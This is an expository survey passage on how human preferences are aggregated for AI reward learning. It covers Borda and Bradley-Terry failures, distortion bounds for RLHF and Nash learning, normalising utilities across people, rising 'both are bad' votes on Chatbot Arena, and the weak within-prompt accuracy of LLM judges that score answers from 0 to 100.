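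Suppose X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the vote, and Y beats Z with 90%. Y then has the highest Borda count, although without Z in the data X would lead Y by 0.55 to 0.45. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all these votes predicts that 46% of people prefer X to Y, but 60% do. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that reward learning inherits.

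Raters could also exploit the rule. If a fifth of the people who love X falsely voted for Z over Y, Y's count would fall to 0.56 and X would come first.

Borda count ignores strength here because it is an average of ranks. For the 60%, X's lead of 7 over Y counts as much as Y's lead of 1 over Z, since each is one place in the order. If the same people chose by the Bradley-Terry rule, X would lead by 0.60 to 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think underweighting strong preferences is always bad, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

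They tested pooling on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data under the opposite criterion, so that a model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness alone, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

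A model that predicted a distribution of utilities for each answer could detect the conflict between the criteria. When the researchers scored answers by a very pessimistic estimate from that distribution, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. This approach works by avoiding answers that people judge very differently, so it would not necessarily favor an answer that a minority badly needs.

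### Distortion, or how much average utility is lost

Noise put the right answer first in some of these examples. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how reliable it is in general. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

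The analysis takes one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone and a higher β means less noise. If people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases, β is about 4.6.

The bounds use the quantity

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

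which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10.

| Method | Any policy permitted | Policy must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | More than D (about β or more when β is large), at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

Nash learning from human feedback looks, without fitting scores, for a policy that wins at least half the pooled votes on average against every other permitted policy. This policy may be a random mixture of answers. No method that gets one comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee.

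The proof of that lower limit uses a population whose votes contain no information. In an example with β = 4.6 and many answers, 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, but the majority votes against it only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. The two groups' votes cancel, so the special answer gets 50% of the vote against each other answer. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those also split the vote evenly.

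No method can find the special answer in these data except by luck, although its average utility is 0.187, about 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other answer. That ratio approaches 2.34 as the majority's preference gets weaker. The cause is again saturation. A preference of 0.01 moves a vote 1.15 percentage points away from even, but a preference a hundred times as strong moves it only 49 points, rather than the 115 that a proportional effect would give.

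Reward models do worse when training must keep the policy close to a reference model, because they fit the common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones. The proof uses three answers, as in this example with β = 4.6. Suppose 95% of people value answer c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while 5% value b at 1 and the others at 0. If c appears in the data a hundred times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. Answer b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins 5.1%, so the reward model scores b above a. If the reference model almost never produces c, training can only shift probability between a and b. It therefore favors b, whose average utility is 0.05, over a, whose average utility is 0.21.

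In this example, the answers that raters compare differ greatly from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large a reward model's distortion can be when the two match, which is roughly the case when developers collect comparisons on the reference model's own answers. The exponential bound is therefore a reason for caution when reusing comparisons of other answers, more than a prediction for every training run. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, a reward model's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any value of β.

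Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is. If each person's less preferred answer is worth 0, the average utility in the opening example is 1.5 for B and 0.7 for A, a ratio of 2.1. Making both answers worth 10 units more to everyone would lower the ratio to 1.07 without changing any votes. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 gives the ratio a definite meaning, but comparisons can't show where in that range a person's answers lie.

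Giving different people different answers can reduce the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a policy that varies with the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, the bound D holds within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the proofs, though choosing between four coffees probably divides people less than many questions put to a chatbot.

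### Whether one person's unit equals another's

Brodkey and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging ratings from different people, as if a point meant the same to all of them. Many economists and philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense, because a person's choices between lotteries fix their utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* states the objection that these utilities give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

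In the opening example, tripling the utilities of the seventy would put A ahead by 210 to 150 without changing how any of them ranks lotteries. The noise in their votes doesn't show whether the original or tripled utilities are right, because people who care three times as much but choose with three times as much noise vote in exactly the same way. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming everyone has the same β, so their model already contains a comparison between people. Under that assumption, anyone who chooses more consistently counts as caring more, when they may just be more careful.

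The best-known reply is to normalise each person's range, setting their worst option at 0 and their best at 1 before adding up the scores. If A and B are the only options, this erases the differences in strength. Everyone's gap becomes 1, and A wins by 70 to 30. Differences in strength can affect the result only if the range includes other options. If everyone's full range is 10 units, B wins by 15 to 7. If the thirty instead have a range of 50 units, their gap of 5 shrinks to 0.1, and A wins by 7 to 3.

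The result therefore depends heavily on which options the range covers. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by the economist David Pearce with two plans for five children. Under the first plan, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only these two plans, the first wins by four to one. If it also covers conceivable plans under which each of the other children would die, one toy becomes a tiny fraction of the range, and the second plan wins.

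Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from axioms. They require a social ranking that is rational under risk, respects unanimous preferences and ignores who holds which preference. They then relax one of two further conditions. Letting the ranking depend on which options are available leads to a range over those options, while letting it depend on preferences about unavailable options leads to a range over all possible ones. For reward modelling, the second version requires knowing where two answers fall between the best and worst a rater can conceive, which comparing those two answers doesn't show.

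The axioms don't establish that everyone's best and worst options are equally good and bad. *Statistical normalization methods* gives three things normalising might mean: that people's ranges really are equal, that people should count equally for the sake of fairness, or that there is no fact about how their ranges compare but a common scale is still needed. The fairness reading seems the most defensible for training a public chatbot, since normalising stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything. It also removes the advantage of exaggerating, because multiplying all one's reported utilities no longer has any effect, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes.

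But even the goal of giving raters equal influence doesn't require equalising their ranges. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that it would be just as fair to set each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1. *Statistical normalization methods* favours equal variance. Suppose one rater scores four answers 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their ranges are equal, but the first rater's scores vary more because they are all at the extremes. Equalising the variance therefore multiplies the second rater's gaps by about 1.4 relative to the first's.

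Another reply is to give everyone an equal budget to divide among improvements, much like the fixed budget in the payment scheme of Whitfill and Slocum. Suppose each person has 100 points and divides them in proportion to how much they care. If each of the seventy has 10 units at stake across all questions, each puts 10 points on A, for a total of 700. If each of the thirty also has 10 units at stake, each puts 50 points on B, for a total of 1,500, and B wins. If each of the thirty has 50 units at stake, each puts only 10 points on B, and A wins by 700 to 300. Equal budgets therefore assume that everyone has the same total at stake. They also assume that people face similar sets of questions, since a rater who sees only trivial edits has to use the whole budget on them.

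Real money gives everyone a common unit without assuming equal stakes. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that this requires, among other things, that having more of the good used as the unit doesn't change how people value everything else in terms of it (no wealth effects). The paper doesn't claim that the resulting numbers reflect how strongly people feel. This matters in the Pell Grant example, where the students who most need the information may be the least able to pay for it.

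Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem differently. They take the developer's preferences as the target, so there is only one person's utility to maximise. This assumes that labellers report what an improvement is worth to the developer rather than to themselves.

Normalising each rater's scores to a 0–1 range also hides whether the rater would accept any of the answers. Suppose a rater values rejecting both answers at 0 and the answers themselves at −9 and −10. If the range covers only the answers, the −9 answer gets a 1 and counts as much as another rater's ideal answer. Including rejection in the range gives the answers 0.1 and 0, and rejection 1.

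## Chatbot Arena votes that both answers are bad

Since April 2023, voters on the website Chatbot Arena have been able to reject both answers they are shown. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Picking a winner or a tie compares the two answers, but "both are bad" is an absolute verdict because it depends on whether either answer is good enough.

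Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether people's idea of "good enough" stays the same over time. They studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had never changed version. Voters called both answers bad more and more often for the same pairs. But when they did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

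### A verdict with an acceptability threshold

In Chen and colleagues' model of a verdict, the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities qₐ and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

max(qₐ, q_b) < r,

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose a voter sees answer A as a 6 and answer B as a 4. With a threshold of 5, the vote goes to A. With a threshold of 7, the vote is "both are bad", although the voter still thinks A is better by the same amount.

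In this model, a vote for A shows that A is acceptable but not whether B is. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival platform that replaces the tie button with "both good", but a vote for one answer there still doesn't show whether the other is acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for every pair, which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

For a fixed pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes can rise because voters raise their threshold or because they look more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in both cases. The share can also rise because the answers get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts. The model doesn't account for voters who find both answers unacceptable but still vote for the less bad one. The share could rise just because these voters get used to choosing "both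 are bad" instead.

### More rejections of unchanged models

Chen and colleagues kept 106 models with fixed versions and excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. Some of the 106 are dated snapshots that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and the others are open models whose weights came out in a single release. The researchers then fitted a regression in which each pair of models has its own baseline and all pairs share one monthly trend. The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so the trend comes only from comparing votes on the same pair at different times.

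| Vote on a fixed pair | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A simpler check gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen, and the average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by roughly 1.5 points a month.

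The direction of the trend is clearer than its speed. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month from May 2023 to August 2024 would total about 26 points, but the researchers' monthly estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points. The 1.71-point rate is higher because voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the share rose faster. The paper's annualised rate of about 21 points therefore looks high for the whole period, for which the monthly estimates imply about 14 points a year.

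Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all Arena battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, with a low of 13.8% in between. The models improved a great deal over those 15 months. An average model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from the first, counting a tie as half a win. Someone using the share of rejections as an absolute measure of quality would have wrongly concluded that AI had made no progress.

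### A stable order, but ratings that can shrink

The extra rejections came from votes that would otherwise have had a winner, not from ties. Among the votes that still had a winner, the stronger model's share could have moved by at most about 2 points in either direction during 2024, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The share was less stable in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The share pools many pairs of models, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

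Even if voters' preferences are stable, a rising threshold for an acceptable answer can affect ratings meant to be purely relative. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the way Arena's leaderboard does, counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Suppose the stronger model of a pair wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 70 votes in 100 have a winner, the stronger model scores 61.7%, a lead of 83 points on Arena's scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds. If only 56 have a winner because more voters reject both answers, its score drops to 59.3% and its lead to 66 points. The order stays the same, but the lead shrinks by a fifth even though voters who pick a winner favour the stronger model as much as before.

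Counting a "both are bad" vote as half a win is only one convention. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of a later Arena dataset, codes it as 0, the same as a loss.

### Harder prompts, altered models or a new interface

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI can do. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model had assigned to all prompts by the same criteria. These controls reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

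However, the log doesn't contain the prompts, and the recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. The researchers calculate that unrecorded features could cancel the trend if they were as strongly related to it as the recorded ones and if a full set of features explained 23% of the variation, about twelve times what the recorded ones explain. That would be a large omission, but whether two answers fail surely depends a lot on what the user asked. On prompts that recur often enough for the log to flag them, the trend was 1.61, but there were too few votes to rule out zero.

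A model with fixed weights can also behave differently if the company running it changes the system prompt or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking the length of each model's answers. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed their strict test of stability. Answers from Llama 3 70B got about 6% longer each month, and answers from Claude 3 Opus got about 3% shorter. On pairs of models that passed, the trend was 1.16 points a month, which is lower than the main estimate but still far from zero. These pairs also had fewer rejections to begin with.

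Arena's operators changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, and a more prominent button for rejecting both answers could have attracted more votes. But the jumps in rejections at the eleven largest changes averaged 1.6 points, the same as at dates the researchers picked for comparison. When they counted only movement between page changes, the trend was 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how many changes they included. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose by almost a third and rejections of unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points, a jump that remains unexplained. Without that final week, the main estimate is 1.56.

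Changes in prompts, altered models and changes to the interface could each explain some of the rise. But the lowest estimate across all 28 versions of the analysis was still a rise of 0.97 points a month, so these factors together seem unlikely to explain all of it.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, because the share of rejections could have risen without anyone changing their mind if enthusiasts had voted first and sceptics later. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, rejections of unchanged pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter comparison, limited to cases where the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. The standard error was larger there, at 0.68, because only 11,642 votes qualified.

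Later newcomers were also harsher. For the same pair, the chance that an identifier's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that the identifier first appeared. By August 2024, that chance was 11.6 points higher than in May 2023.

These identifiers come from network addresses, so they don't reliably separate returning voters from newcomers. Many people at a university or an office may share one address, so the "same voter" can be a changing group. A regular voter whose address changes looks like a newcomer. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, an early release of Arena data, also counted people by address, with about 53,000 votes from 19,000 addresses. These errors make it hard to determine how much of the drift happened within individuals, but they don't imply that the models themselves contributed to it.

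Growing familiarity with the fourth button may explain part of the drift. In any given month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". Controlling for the number of earlier votes reduced the trend among returning voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month. Votes from new identifiers also became harsher. Regular voters with new addresses could account for some of that change, but practice on the site can't explain it among real newcomers.

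The votes also can't show whether people raised their thresholds or looked more closely. The later labels are more accurate if voters in 2024 noticed factual errors that voters in 2023 had missed, but if they noticed the same errors and no longer tolerated them, the standard has changed. Chen and colleagues propose testing this with answers whose flaws researchers already know.

### Why a standard might follow the average

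Chen and colleagues explain the drift with the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge a stimulus by its difference from an internal reference point. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* states that the average of the stimuli in the context determines that point. If the answers a person has seen average 50 on a quality scale, an answer that scores 55 seems good. After better models raise the average to 70, the same answer is 15 below the reference point and seems bad.

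Range-frequency theory, by the psychologist Allen Parducci, adds more detail about the context. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to student satisfaction. A judgment J is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1:

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F,

where R is the item's position between the worst and best items in the context, F is its position in the ranking, and w is the weight on R. Suppose someone has seen answers worth 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80. The answer worth 50 is halfway between the extremes, so R is 0.5, and it beats three of the other four, so F is 0.75. With equal weights, J is 0.63. If the answers are instead worth 20, 50, 70, 75 and 80, R is still 0.5, but F falls to 0.25 and J to 0.38. The answer seems worse although neither it nor the extremes have changed.

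The ranking part of the theory implies that people tend to use each label for a fixed share of what they see. This could help explain why Arena's overall share of rejections was about the same at the end of the period as at the start, even though the models had improved. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports a parallel in colour perception. Its two experiments confirmed that people move the boundary of "blue" when blue stimuli become more or less frequent, and range-frequency theory could predict the size of the shift.

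Both theories predict harsher verdicts on old models, so the Arena trend doesn't favour one over the other. It also isn't strong evidence for either, because the average rating of the models on Arena rose almost linearly with calendar time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes about equally well.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that people become harsher right after seeing a strong model. Arena chooses the models in each battle, so voters don't decide how strong the previous pair was. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, the next vote was 0.11 points less likely to be "both are bad", which is indistinguishable from no effect.

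They think this fits a reference point that builds up over many encounters. Over the whole period, rejections of fixed pairs rose by 7.3 points for every 100-point rise in the average rating of the models on Arena. If better models caused that rise, a single battle made up at most roughly 1% of a voter's reference point, because a larger share would have produced a visible contrast effect. There were only about three votes per identifier on average, so most of the experience that raised voters' standards must have come from using AI elsewhere. That would also explain why newcomers arrived with a higher standard, but the log doesn't record what else people had used.

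### Re-anchoring with frozen models

If voters' standards rise for all models at once, a developer can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the increase in rejections for others. Suppose a model's rejection rate goes from 15% to 22% between January and June, while the rate for pairs of other, unchanged models rises by 6 points. The developer then has only 1 point of the increase to explain by something specific to the model.

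Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Without a correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. An operator who watched each model separately would have concluded that seventeen unchanged models were getting worse. After the researchers subtracted monthly effects estimated only from other models' pairs, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

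The correction works whatever caused the shared drift, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. A general shift to harder prompts would also raise rejections on all the frozen pairs, and subtracting the monthly effects would remove that increase. Showing voters the same saved prompts and answers in every period would be a stricter anchor, because it would also keep the task fixed.

Arena already anchors its ratings in another sense. LMArena's 2025 post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the rating of one frozen model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and expresses all other ratings relative to it. This makes ratings from different dates comparable, but it doesn't set a threshold for acceptable answers, because Mixtral would stay at 1114 even if voters came to reject all of its answers.

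Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used "both are bad" votes to give the scale a zero with a meaning. They add a fictitious bad model with a score of 0 and set the probability that a voter rejects answers from models with scores a and b at

1 / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two models that both score 0 get a rejection a third of the time, and two that both score 2 get one about 6% of the time, so a score can indicate how good a model is in absolute terms. But the fictitious model is only as stable as the voters' threshold. If the rejection rate for two equally good models rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, as the average for the fourteen pairs did, each model's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, or 88 points on Arena's scale, even though neither model had changed.

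The same problem, which psychometricians would describe as a change in rater severity over time, affects any dataset that records whether answers are acceptable. If a developer collected labels on older models' answers in 2023 and on newer models' answers in 2024, the raters would have judged the newer answers by a harsher standard. A reward model trained on the combined labels would underestimate how much better the newer answers are, and one trained with the option to reject every answer would learn a threshold somewhere between the two years' standards. Comparisons collected in both years would be safer to combine, at least if raters had to pick a winner.

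Subtracting a monthly effect corrects a rejection rate but not individual labels, since it doesn't show which of the 2023 acceptances would have become rejections a year later. A developer could instead include the date in the model and use repeated items to estimate how the threshold moved. Removing all of the drift may be wrong, though, because if people now need more from AI, their current standard is the right one for deciding whether a product satisfies them. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and the re-anchored figures.

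### Arena votes after August 2024

Later figures show the overall share of rejections falling. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, gives figures for battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers in about 17–20% of these battles before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after the release of OpenAI's o1, and about 9% most recently. On software prompts from experts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

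These figures are evidence against a strong version of range-frequency theory in which people always reject the same share of what they see. They don't show that standards stopped rising, because the top 25 models changed over the period and the rate reflects both better answers and any change in the voters' threshold. If voters would have rejected an unchanged pair 10 percentage points more often by the end, the models improved by more than the fall from 20% to 9% suggests. Gostev also notes that users' prompts and expectations have changed since Arena's early days.

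Changes to the site make later votes harder to compare with the 2023–24 log. In May 2025, Arena launched a new interface that lets people continue a conversation after voting. Two newly chosen models then answer the next question, with earlier answers as context. After a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the rejected answer from its side of the screen. LMArena found that about 30% of votes in its 2025 data came from the second or later round of a conversation, and that all the Gemini models did worse in those rounds.

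Unlike the earlier log, LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 includes both the full text of prompts and answers and the votes that "both are bad." Users almost never repeat a prompt across different pairs of models, so the data alone can't show a change in standards. But researchers could give the saved answers to new voters and check how many they still accept.

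## A language-model judge scoring answers from 0 to 100

Developers often ask a language-model judge to grade each answer from 0 to 100 instead of collecting human votes. The grade looks like an absolute score, and comparing the grades of several answers should also show which is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well such comparisons pick the best answer, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each.

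Two of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge, which the paper names as OpenAI's GPT-5, had to return one whole number covering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Each answer also had a reference score as a stand-in for its true quality. Landesberg then simulated best-of-4, breaking ties at random.

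The main measure of success is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74 and the best possible pick is 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same grade leaves the choice to chance, so its recovery is zero, however accurate that shared grade is.

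The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice, and recovery was 21.0%. Yet across all answers, its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept as a sign that the judge works.

### Prompt averages and deviations from them

A grade can be split into the average grade for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

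S(x, y) = m(x) + d(x, y).

Best-of-N depends only on the deviations, because all the answers to a prompt share the same average. The overall correlation depends on both the deviations and the averages, and the averages can dominate it. The table gives an invented example with an easy prompt and a hard one.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, reference | 88 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
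| Easy prompt, judge | 92 | 90 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, reference | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Hard prompt, judge | 55 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

This judge ranks the answers to each prompt in exactly the wrong order, so the correlation between the deviations is −1. The overall correlation is still 0.96, because the judge gives higher scores on the prompt with the better answers.

In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. These figures imply that the two sets of prompt averages had a correlation of about 0.53, and the overall correlation is then

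0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47.

Nearly nine tenths of the overall correlation therefore came from the prompt averages, which are no help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

This is almost the reverse of a reward model trained on pairwise choices, where the data determine the order of answers within each prompt but not their level. The judge's grades carry some information about level across prompts but lose much of the order within each one. A developer could use the grades to find prompts that the models handle badly, but couldn't use the correlation to set a pass mark, because adding 20 to every grade would leave the correlation unchanged. Correcting the level requires trusted labels.

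The choice of answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg had a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier pipeline and used them as given. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes that pipeline, which used the same kinds of answers to Arena prompts. Its reference scores are GPT-5's grades, not human votes, and its judge is the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. If the later study uses the same reference scores, its results measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people.

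It is also unclear which judge produced the main results. The later paper says that GPT-5 ran at temperature 0, the setting that removes most randomness, but Landesberg and Narayan say this setting was not available for GPT-5. In a separate pilot with 40 prompts, GPT-5's grades had a recovery of 79.8%, almost four times the main figure. GPT-4.1-nano, tested against a different reference, had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main results, although its recovery was only 2%. The main results may therefore come from the smaller model, so they are better evidence of how a judge can fail than of how good GPT-5 is.

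The gap between the two correlations doesn't depend on that one judge. Landesberg also tested five others on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

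GPT-5.2 did far better than the rest, but it may have had an advantage if the reference scores came from the closely related GPT-5. A test on 512 mathematics prompts avoids this problem because each answer is either right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%. The gap was smaller, as expected, because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts.

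Newer judges can also struggle when the differences are hard to see. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked evaluators to pick the best of four research ideas. GPT-5.5 picked correctly 29% of the time when the ideas were ranked by conference reviews and 34% when they were ranked by citations, compared with 25% by chance. Most evaluators could tell strongly rejected ideas from ordinary rejects but could not make finer distinctions among the better ones. Reviews and citations are noisy standards, so no judge could be right every time. But Xin and colleagues also trained a small reward model on pairs of ideas, and it reached about 41% on both tests, so GPT-5.5 missed some of the useful information in the ideas.

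### What direct comparison recovers

The judge in Landesberg's main test could use 101 grades but used only about 20. It gave the same grade to both answers in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When its grades differed, it gave the better answer the higher grade 68% of the time.

Landesberg also had the judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, to test whether it detected differences that its grades didn't show. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie.

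| | Separate grades | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Better answer favoured, when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Same, counting each tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers received the same grade although their reference scores differed. Direct comparison picked a winner in 98% of these pairs, and its verdicts were 78.5% accurate. So the judge could often detect a difference between equally graded answers when asked to compare them. The sample included 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods. If the stored grades came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, some of the improvement would be due to the change of model.

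Direct comparison did worse than separate grading in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate grades. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they show that developers can't assume comparisons will work better. Comparisons also lose the information about level that separate grades provide.

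To check whether selection was poor because the judge used few distinct grades, Landesberg rounded every grade to one of 20 levels. Recovery stayed at 20.7% on the 3,741 prompts tested, but the rounding changed little because the grades already took about 20 values. A more informative simulation varied the number of levels while holding the judge's underlying noise fixed. Recovery was 57.6% with unlimited levels, 54.9% with 20, and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels are therefore nearly enough if the judge spreads its grades over them. The high tie rate must come mostly from grades clustering on a few levels, and from answers that really are similar.

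Even when its grades differed, the judge was wrong about a third of the time, so ties are only part of the problem. Combining the available direct comparisons on the same 3,741 prompts raised recovery to 51.3% of the possible gain. Some of the remaining shortfall reflects missing data, because hardly any prompt had all six comparisons.

### Grades that bunch on a few numbers

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found the same crowding, which they call heaping, in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either 1 or 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, models give multiples of 5 and 10 more often than other scores. There are 21 multiples of 5 in that range, which may be why Landesberg's judge used about 20 grades. The pattern could come from training text, where round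 numbers are more common. Licht and colleagues note that "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent" in one large training set.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case in grading Thai bar-exam essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 could give half marks, but all 15 of its grades on a shared set of essays were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the crude grades didn't come from failing to engage with the essays. Grades like these amount to pass or fail, and the 4-point gap between them doesn't measure how much better one essay is than another.

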